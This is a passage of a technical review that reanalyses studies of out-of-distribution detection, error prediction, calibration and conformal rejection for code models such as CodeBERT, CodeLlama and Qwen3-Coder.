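The best fine-tuned version of CodeBERT reached 73.5%, compared with 73.9% without fine-tuning. Ievtushenko and colleagues interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning improves classification but worsens detection, but a gap of 0.4 points from single training runs cannot support that interpretation.

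They also blame fine-tuning for the weaker results in layers 10 to 12. The figure for each layer seems to be the best result from three versions of CodeBERT, including one without fine-tuning. If so, the version without fine-tuning scored at most 70.8% at layer 12, about three points below its result at layer 3. The decline towards the last layer must then exist before fine-tuning.

The evidence from text is clearer. Uppaal and colleagues compared RoBERTa before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Each cell lists the AUROC for nearest neighbours first and Mahalanobis distance second.

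| Familiar data | Outliers | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from another task | 100.0% / 100.0% | 92.2% / 94.5% |
| Film reviews | Film reviews from another source | 96.7% / 99.6% | 86.5% / 89.3% |
| News topics | Other topics from the same collection | 81.6% / 55.0% | 92.5% / 87.7% |

Fine-tuning hurt detection when the outliers came from another source and helped when they were new classes from the same source. Ganguly and colleagues base their claim that fine-tuning leaves gaps in a source's cluster on the first result. For the second, Uppaal and colleagues found that topics from one source overlap before fine-tuning, and that learning to separate the known topics also separates the unknown ones from them. Stopping fine-tuning early can limit the harm. In one experiment with newsgroup posts, Mahalanobis AUROC was 95.5% after one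 epoch and 91.9% after ten.

Film reviews from another source are the closest counterpart to functions from another project, because the labels stay the same in both. After fine-tuning, nearest-neighbour detection fell by ten points on the reviews but by almost nothing on code. One likely reason is that the code classifier learned so little. It labelled only 61.4% of the test functions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The fine-tuning also left most of CodeBERT's original weights unchanged, adding small trainable matrices and retraining only the last three layers in full. A task that the model can learn well would better test whether fine-tuning harms detection on code.

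The effect also varies with the fine-tuning method. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) reports that CLIP detected outliers better after fine-tuning with its image and text encoders frozen.

Text researchers have also found ways to avoid choosing a layer. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) computes a score at every layer of a text classifier and combines them. The combined score did better than even an oracle's choice of the best single layer for each task. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) instead averages the embeddings of all layers and measures how central the result is among the training data. Either method would suit CodeBERT, whose best layer depended on the shift.

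### Distance is a weak guide to errors

Ievtushenko and colleagues sorted the test functions by distance and divided them into ten bins of 169. They measured distance at layer 3 of the version of CodeBERT fine-tuned with an added contrastive loss, using whitening and one neighbour. The model's accuracy was 83.4% in the nearest bin and 47.9% in the farthest, where it was no better than guessing. The share of patched functions it wrongly classified as vulnerable rose from 16.7% to 63.1%.

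Yet distance predicts errors poorly over the whole test set, with an AUROC of 59.3%. The two results are compatible because the extreme bins are unusual. Accuracy over the nearest three bins was 71.6%, so the second and third must have averaged about 66%. Most of the accuracy advantage of familiar code is therefore in the nearest tenth, where near copies of training functions would also be.

The test's design contributes to the low figure. The two halves of a pair have opposite labels but nearly the same text, so their distances are probably similar. If the classifier gives both halves the same answer, only one is right, and distance cannot show which. In the new-project group, accuracy was 51.7% and the classifier got both halves right in 18.9% of pairs, so it must have given both halves the same answer in about 66% of pairs and got both wrong in about 15%. For later dates, these shares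 are about 75% and 5%.

These figures also cast doubt on Ievtushenko and colleagues' conclusion that the model systematically misreads the repair, which they infer because its 18.9% score on pairs is below the 25% that independent guesses would achieve. A low score on pairs mainly means that the classifier does not notice the edit. A classifier that ignored the repair and always gave both halves of a pair the same answer would get no pairs completely right but still be 50% accurate.

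Ganguly and colleagues found a similar limit with chatbot responses. When the safe and harmful versions of a response differed by as little as a word, and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95, no method did significantly better than chance.

#### Abstaining on distant code

A detector could use distance to decide when the classifier should abstain. Ievtushenko and colleagues call the nearest three bins safe, the next three a boundary zone, and the last four dangerous. They report 71.6% accuracy on the safe zone and 53.4% on the dangerous one, and present the first figure as the result of abstaining on dangerous code. But the 71.6% also excludes the boundary zone, so reaching it would mean abstaining on 70% of functions. The overall accuracy of 61.4% implies about 62% in the boundary zone, so abstaining only on the dangerous 40% would give about 67% on the rest, a gain of five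 or six points.

CodeBERT's distances are even worse at predicting another model's errors. Ievtushenko and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a generative code model, as a vulnerability classifier and sorted its answers by CodeBERT's distances. Accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest bin to 53.9% in the farthest, and the AUROC for ranking errors was 55.6%. They recommend a frozen CodeBERT as a guard for larger models because it takes less than 5 milliseconds per function. But a guard that ranks errors only slightly better than chance would miss most of them or reject many correct answers.

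#### Later code and new projects

Functions from 2024 were farthest from the training data, with a mean distance of 0.705, compared with about 0.65 for new projects and new patterns and 0.49 for the familiar groups. But the classifier was more accurate on the 2024 functions (57.4%) than on new projects (51.7%). With so few pairs, that gap has a margin of error of about six points, so the order could be due to chance. Still, the result shows that the group with the largest distance need not have the lowest accuracy.

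The kind of flaw mattered more than distance in some cases. Out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787) and uses of memory after its release (CWE-416) had similar mean distances, 0.546 and 0.566, but accuracies of 72.2% and 54.2%. CWE-416 flaws often depend on events far apart in a program, which a shortened function may not include.

Ievtushenko and colleagues also looked at how close patched functions lie to vulnerable training examples. The share wrongly flagged as vulnerable rose from 9.4% in the least close tenth to 58.8% in the closest tenth. They suggest using this closeness to filter out false alarms, but they tested it only on patched functions, where every alarm is false. Real vulnerabilities probably also lie close to vulnerable examples, so the filter could discard correct alarms.

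### Scores from models that generate code

A generative model offers another possible familiarity score, since it assigns a probability to each token of a program given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities:

```
perplexity(x) = 2^( −(1/N) · [log2 p(token_1) + ... + log2 p(token_N)] )
```

Perplexity is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty, and it rises as the tokens become less expected. On code, it can depend heavily on a few tokens. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) found extreme spikes at identifiers, literals, separators and places where the tokenizer splits a word oddly. The study was about how hard code is for people to understand, but the same spikes could make a familiar program with one unusual constant look unfamiliar.

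A ratio of two models' probabilities can cancel such spikes. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare a model fine-tuned on the familiar data with the base model from which it came:

```
score(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x)
```

Suppose a program has nine ordinary tokens and one long random constant. The fine-tuned model gives each ordinary token a probability of 0.8, the base model gives each 0.5, and both give the constant a probability of one in a million. The constant raises the fine-tuned model's perplexity from 1.25 to about 4.9, but with or without it, the program is about 69 times (1.6⁹) as probable under the fine-tuned model as under the base model.

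The ratio worked almost perfectly on text. With newsgroup posts as familiar data and sentences from film reviews as outliers, it reached an AUROC of 100%, while the likelihood from Llama-7B alone had an AUROC of 0.8%. Length probably explains much of the 0.8%, because a likelihood multiplies one probability per token and so tends to be higher for short texts. With full-length film reviews as outliers, the likelihood alone reached 75.5%.

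No published study seems to have tested this ratio as a detector on a code model. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) comes close by comparing the loss of base and fine-tuned models on several code datasets. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.243 and 0.269 nats per token on held-out data from the fine-tuning corpus, which is the direction the ratio requires. But these figures are averages over whole datasets, so they do not show whether the score could separate individual programs.

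Two other recent detection studies do not show whether a code model can recognise unfamiliar programs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) uses basic Python problems only as outliers that are very different from its familiar text. The "code" benchmark of Ganguly and colleagues tests harmful prompts, not programs.

### Layers in larger code models

The closest evidence from larger models is about correctness under distribution shift. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then judge them with a single "yes" or "no". They trained linear classifiers on one layer's hidden state to predict whether the judgement was right, and tested them on a different programming language. Unlike Ievtushenko and colleagues, they chose the layer without using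 any shifted data.

For Qwen3-Coder, AUROC fell from 76.1% on the training language to 66.8% on the others. A second method looked for the six directions within a layer that control the model's answer, so that copying the values along them from one program's hidden state to another's should also switch the answer. The AUROC of a classifier that used only these directions fell less, from 75.8% to 72.8%. Six random directions gave between 48% and 61%, so using fewer dimensions does not alone explain the improvement.

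In gpt-oss-20b, however, the six directions had no significant advantage over the best other method. At layers 17 to 21, copying them switched the answer almost every time, but they predicted correctness in a new language at only 52% to 58%. At layers 11 and 13, copying them switched the answer less reliably, but they predicted correctness better, at 56% to 68%. In Qwen3-Coder, the layers where copying the directions almost always switched the answer were still informative about correctness. The best layer therefore has to be found separately for each model, and Campos and colleagues show that this is possible without looking at the shifted test data.

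## Do uncertainty estimates warn that a code model will be wrong?

Most users of a code model care less about whether an input is familiar than about whether the answer is right. An uncertainty estimate is a score that should rise when the model is likely to be wrong, which is a different aim from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Suppose that a vulnerability classifier reads these two pieces of code:

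```
A                                B
for (i = 0; i <= n; i++)         gets(zq_inbuf_77);
    a[i] = 0;
```

Code A looks like hundreds of loops in the training data, and the classifier labels it safe. That label is wrong if the array has n elements, because `<=` then makes the loop write past the end of the array. Code B comes from a project with strange names. The classifier labels it vulnerable, which is correct because `gets` never checks the length of its input. An OOD detector should flag only B, and an error predictor should flag only A.

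AUROC can measure performance on both tasks. For error prediction, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

### Java code from other versions, projects and authors

Li and colleagues compared the two tasks in their 2021 study of seven open-source Java projects. They trained code2vec, a network that represents a method as a set of paths through its syntax tree, to predict the method's name. In `x + y`, for example, one path runs from `x` up to the addition and down to `y`. They also trained a network with only an embedding layer and one other layer to fill in a missing piece of code. The table gives accuracy on familiar code, then on shifted code.

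| Shift | Method naming | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Versions from 2013 to 2021 | 30.0% / 29.1% | 45.5% / 44.3% |
| Spring Framework to Gradle | 28.5% / 27.3% | 48.4% / 40.1% |
| Hibernate to Hadoop | 55.0% / 28.4% | 50.8% / 39.2% |
| Presto to Elasticsearch | 47.4% / 20.1% | 50.4% / 40.1% |
| Another Elasticsearch author | 45.7% / 23.3% | 47.8% / 44.4% |

The relative drop in accuracy was less than 3% across versions and up to 57.6% across projects. Li and colleagues note that most files in a project stay the same between versions, so many of the files treated as shifted were probably in the training data. They also conclude that simple networks are more robust. Their evidence is that the completion network lost less accuracy, but the two networks did different tasks. A new project contains many method names that never occur in the old one, and code2vec cannot predict a name outside its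 vocabulary. Part of code2vec's drop in accuracy may therefore come from new-class shift, even though Li and colleagues assume that the correct label is always known.

They tested five uncertainty methods from earlier work on images and text:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP) needs no change for code.
- Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number fitted on validation data, and also needs no change.
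- Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and combines the results.
- Mutation testing makes many small random changes to the network's weights and counts how often the predicted label changes.
- Dissector trains a small classifier on each of several layers and checks whether support for the final answer grows from layer to layer. It needs a choice of layers for each network, and the completion network offered only its embedding layer.

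The next table shows their average AUROC for error prediction, over five validation sets of unshifted code, and for OOD detection, over nine shifted test sets.

| Method | Naming, errors | Naming, OOD | Completion, errors | Completion, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.1% | 53.7% | 84.8% | 52.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 64.8% | 52.1% | 84.5% | 53.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.1% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 50.4% |
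| Mutation testing | 77.1% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 54.4% |
| Dissector | 85.1% | 55.0% | 62.1% | 52.1% |

Several methods predicted errors well, but none reliably detected out-of-distribution (OOD) code. Low OOD scores are what one should expect from a method that responds only to likely errors, though Li and colleagues treat them as a limitation and say that Dissector "falls short" at the task. For example, code2vec was 27.3 points less accurate on Elasticsearch than on Presto, and dropout predicted its errors on Presto with an AUROC of 86.7%. If dropout's scores depended only on whether a prediction was right, its AUROC for OOD detection would be 50 + 36.7 · 0.273 ≈ 60.0%, close to the 58.7% that Li and colleagues report. Across versions, accuracy on method naming fell by less than a point, so even a perfect error predictor could not have exceeded an AUROC of 50.4% for OOD detection.

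Dropout probably failed on code completion because the completion network had no dropout layer. Li and colleagues blame the shallow network, but their parameter table lists a dropout rate only for code2vec. Without a dropout layer, every run would give the same answer. The method's Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, supports this explanation. On the version data it was 54.3%, almost identical to the network's error rate of 54.6%. A constant confidence of 100% would make the two equal.

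The scores for mutation testing and Dissector are slightly inflated because Li and colleagues report only the best of four mutation types and of three Dissector variants. Even so, mutation testing was inconsistent. In code completion, it scored 59.9% on code by one new author, where the model's accuracy hardly changed, but only 43.1% on the newest project versions.

### The same shifts with a larger model

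In *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, a generative code model, on the same two tasks and projects. For the project shift, they trained on four projects at once. They also added deep ensembles, which combine five copies of the model trained from different random seeds. They treated completion as choosing a single missing token, so their results do not cover generating whole programs.

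CodeLlama's performance fell much less than code2vec's. Its F1 score for method names dropped from 53.6% to 46.8% on the most distant project, and from 50.9% to 44.5% on the most distant author. These scores are not directly comparable with code2vec's accuracy, because this F1 gives credit for partly correct names and for synonyms, such as "tally" for "count".

Dissector and ensembles were best at predicting errors under these shifts, and mutation testing was sometimes worse than plain MSP. The methods ranked quite differently on OOD detection. Li and colleagues trained on BigCloneEval, a tool for evaluating clone detectors, and used Ruoyiplus, a Java system for managing web back ends, as the unfamiliar project. The table gives a range of AUROC for methods with several variants.

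| Method | Completion | Method naming |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.0% | 59.6% |
| Temperature scaling, with entropy | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69.3–73.1% | 64.8–67.8% |
| Deep ensembles | 63.8–66.5% | 61.9–64.0% |
| Mutation testing | 77.2–78.3% | 73.8–75.4% |
| Dissector | 73.6–74.9% | 66.7–68.6% |

Ensembles were among the best error predictors but did worse than MSP at detecting the new project in code completion, while mutation testing showed the opposite pattern. The comparison used only one pair of projects, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, it shows that a method's success at predicting errors doesn't mean it will be good at detecting new projects, or vice versa.

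Including calibration, Dissector took about 3 times as long as MSP, while ensembles took 50 times as long and mutation testing 124 times. Dissector therefore looks like the best compromise for someone who wants warnings of errors and can access the model's layers.

### Good probabilities can be useless for ranking

Researchers often try to improve uncertainty estimates by calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence so that, for example, predictions made with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested whether calibration helps a code model decide when to abstain. They applied 13 uncertainty signals and three calibration methods to seven models, ranging from CodeBERT to 7-billion-parameter code models. The test data was ordinary, with no added distribution shift.

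Calibration made the probabilities more accurate but hardly changed which predictions would be rejected. For CodeBERT's entropy score on vulnerability detection, calibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the accuracy of the accepted predictions, averaged over all rejection rates, stayed at about 75.4%. This is expected because rejection depends on the order of the scores, which calibration mostly preserves. If calibration turns scores of 0.9 and 0.8 into 0.7 and 0.6, the second prediction is still rejected first.

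That 75.4% is a modest result. CodeBERT was 63.3% accurate, so rejecting predictions at random would give an average of 63.3%. A perfect ranking would give about 92.3% (a − a · ln(a), where a is the accuracy). The entropy score achieved roughly two fifths of the possible improvement over random rejection.

An uncertainty score can be well calibrated and still fail to identify errors. For example, a score that gives every prediction the model's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Mutual information, which measures how much repeated predictions disagree, had a similar problem. On defect prediction with CodeBERT, calibration reduced its calibration error from 72.1% to 0.1%. But across the seven models, the average accuracy after rejecting uncertain predictions was only 77.2% to 84.3%. The models were 76% to 85% accurate, so rejecting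 predictions at random would have achieved about the same result.

Uncertainty estimates also rank errors weakly for DeepSeek-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B. In their earlier paper on input adaptation, Rathnasuriya and Yang report that on vulnerability detection with these models, MSP has an AUROC of about 62% and ensemble variance 56% to 58%. For whole generated programs, perplexity was the best of the four signals they list on HumanEval+, with 62% and 67% for the two models, but no signal exceeded 58% on MBPP+. These figures are close to the weak link between distance and errors in CodeBERT, and far below the 85% that MSP reached on the completion task in the 2021 study. In completion, a missing token often has several plausible candidates, which spreads out the model's probabilities, whereas a vulnerability classifier that fails to detect a missing check can still give its wrong answer a high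 probability.

### Predicting failure before the model writes any code

A model's hidden states may contain more information about errors than its output probabilities do. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B and recorded its hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before it had written anything. A linear probe predicted from that state whether the program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 88.1% on held-out tasks.

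Tasks with longer descriptions tend to be harder, and prompt length alone scored 65.7%. The probe still scored 84.2% after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states. But length is a crude measure of difficulty, and Di Cicco does not test how well the benchmark's own labels of easy, medium and hard would do alone. The model was also limited to 1,024 new tokens per attempt, so the probe may partly be detecting tasks that need a long answer. The data was split at random, so the experiment did not test the probe on tasks from a different distribution.

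Campos and colleagues ran the missing distribution-shift test on two larger models. They trained a probe to predict whether a program was correct in one programming language and tested it on new problems in another. The baseline was the model's probability of answering "yes" when judging whether the program was correct. The table gives AUROC in the training language, then in the others.

| Signal | Qwen3-Coder-30B | gpt-oss-20b |
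|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 75.9% / 75.5% | 69.6% / 69.1% |
| Probe on the hidden state | 87.8% / 79.0% | 85.9% / 69.3% |

The probe was much better than simple confidence in the training language but lost most or all of its lead in other languages. Simple confidence performed about the same across languages, probably because it had not been fitted to one. The probe is therefore the better choice for a user with labelled data from the target language, but without such data, confidence may be just as good.

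The probe transferred less well when it predicted whether the model's own "yes" or "no" was right. When Campos and colleagues moved it from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, to BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call libraries, it did no better than guessing. Its AUROC fell from 69.9% to 48.0% for Qwen3-Coder and from 82.9% to 47.8% for gpt-oss, where 50% is chance.

Much of the probes' signal comes from the problem rather than the solution. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem scored 89.1% in the training language, compared with 88.6% for one also given the solution. For gpt-oss, adding the solution raised the score from 72.0% to 85.1%. Under language shift, every method was weak at choosing between solutions to the same problem, with an AUROC of 58% to 64%. Such scores can help decide which problems need more testing, but they are a poor way to choose the best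 of ten solutions.

EigenScore, a method from research on false statements in text, did not transfer consistently to code. It samples several answers and measures how widely their hidden states spread, on the theory that a model's answers will be similar when it is likely to be right. When Campos and colleagues used it to predict whether Qwen3-Coder would solve a problem, its AUROC was 50.4% on LiveCodeBench and 65.8% on BigCodeBench. Correct programs can take many forms, and a model can repeat the same mistake, so agreement may be a weaker sign of correctness for code than for short factual answers.

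### How conformal prediction works

None of these scores comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one by replacing the single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Take a classifier that sorts flaws into buffer overflows, uses of freed memory and race conditions, and suppose the user wants the set to be right at least 80% of the time:

1. Set aside some labelled functions that the classifier did not train on. This calibration set has nine functions here.
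2. For each one, compute how badly the true label fits, for example as 1 minus its predicted probability. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80.
3. Multiply 80% by the number of calibration functions plus one, which gives 8, and take the eighth score, 0.55, as the threshold.
4. For a new function, keep every label whose score is at most 0.55.

If the classifier gives the three labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04, their scores are 0.50, 0.54 and 0.96. The set then contains two labels, buffer overflow and use of freed memory. A set with several labels, or none, is a sign that the prediction needs attention.

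The guarantee requires the new function to come from the same source as the nine calibration functions. The score of its true label is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. This holds even if the classifier is poor and its probabilities are badly calibrated.

Distribution shift can break the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction. In a new project, the model may usually give true labels low probabilities, so their scores are no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. If half of them exceed the 0.55 cutoff, the prediction sets contain the right label only half the time, although the stated coverage is still 80%. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* addresses this by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompt.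 This improved reliability on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, not on code.

### Rejecting predictions after deployment

Wang and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to code in Prom, their tool for rejecting likely mispredictions. Prom computes a p-value instead of returning a set of labels to the user. The p-value is the share of calibration examples with the predicted label that fit that label at least as badly as the new input does. If all nine calibration functions above were buffer overflows, the new function's score of 0.50 would give a p-value of 2/9, or 22%, because only two of the nine scores are at least that high.

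Existing tools use the whole calibration set, which Wang and colleagues consider unsuitable for code because programs are so varied. A program limited by memory access, for instance, is a poor guide to one limited by arithmetic. Prom therefore keeps only the nearest half of the calibration examples, unless there are fewer than 200, and multiplies each score by a weight that shrinks with distance:

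```
weight_i = exp(−‖v_i − v_new‖² / τ)
adjusted score_i = weight_i · score_i
```

Suppose the new function is so unusual that every weight is 0.5. The two highest calibration scores fall to 0.275 and 0.40, both below the new function's score of 0.50, so the p-value drops from 22% to zero. The weights therefore make Prom react to unfamiliar inputs as well as to low confidence. They also remove the original guarantee, because the counting argument does not hold when the calibration scores shrink and the new score stays the same.

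Prom also computes a confidence score from x, the number of labels in the prediction set. By default, the score is exp(−(x − 1)²/18), and Prom rejects a prediction when both the score and the p-value are below 0.9. A two-class model has at most two labels in the set, so its score never falls below 0.946 and Prom would never reject a prediction with these defaults. Prom did reject predictions in the two-class task of choosing a processor for OpenCL programs, so Wang and colleagues must have used other settings there, perhaps from Prom's automatic parameter search.

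The changes seem to help. Prom's average F1 score for finding mispredictions was 17.6% higher than that of TESSERACT, which relies on a single scoring formula, and ordinary conformal libraries performed worst. Combining four formulas by vote also worked better than using any one of them alone. But Wang and colleagues do not report results for Prom without the distance weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from accounting for variation in code.

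The vulnerability experiment is weaker evidence for Prom than it looks. The researchers trained models to recognise eight types of flaw in code from 2013 to 2020 and tested them on code from 2021 to 2023. Accuracy fell to between 12.5% and 15.6%, close to the 12.5% that guessing would give with eight types of roughly equal size. Prom caught every misprediction, but so would a tool that rejected every prediction, and about 86% of that tool's rejections would be right.

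Wang and colleagues then relabelled up to 5% of the rejected functions and retrained the models, which raised accuracy from 13.5% to 72.5%. The whole dataset has 4,000 functions, so this took fewer than 200 new labels. The large gain suggests that the older and newer code differed in some simple way, such as source or format, that a few examples could correct. Since nearly every prediction was wrong before retraining, a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen functions would show whether Prom's selection mattered.

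### Repairing the input

A system that detects a likely error can also change the input and try again. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) introduced CodeDenoise, which edits the input program without changing the model. It outperformed the alternatives on all 18 models tested, which were built from three pretrained models and six datasets. The paper rules out image-specific techniques because code is discrete and must satisfy complex constraints. That is too strict, since Rathnasuriya and Yang later improved accuracy by making small changes to embeddings.

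Rathnasuriya and Yang repair an input only when a validity score for the original prediction is too low. For classifiers, they propose two such scores. One measures how much the prediction varies between slightly altered copies of the model, and the other measures how far the input's embedding lies from typical examples of each class. Both ideas come from general work on uncertainty, but the program edits used to repair inputs are specific to code.

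On a two-class task, changing an answer either corrects a mistake or creates one, so repair can be only as good as the error detection behind it. Nudging raised CodeBERT's accuracy by 13.4 points, so if it changed 20% of the answers, 16.7% must have gone from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. The system must therefore have found a group of inputs on which CodeBERT did much worse than chance. That would be remarkable, given how poorly the standard signals ranked errors on the larger models. Rathnasuriya and Yang do not report the validity score's AUROC, or the result of reversing every answer with a low score, which would need much less computation.

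Repair can also work only if the correct answer is among the classes the model can predict. Rewriting an unusual solution to a known contest problem, without changing its behaviour, may help a classifier recognise it. If the problem is not one of the classes, the classifier will be wrong however the code is rewritten, and a higher validity score would only make the wrong answer look more trustworthy.
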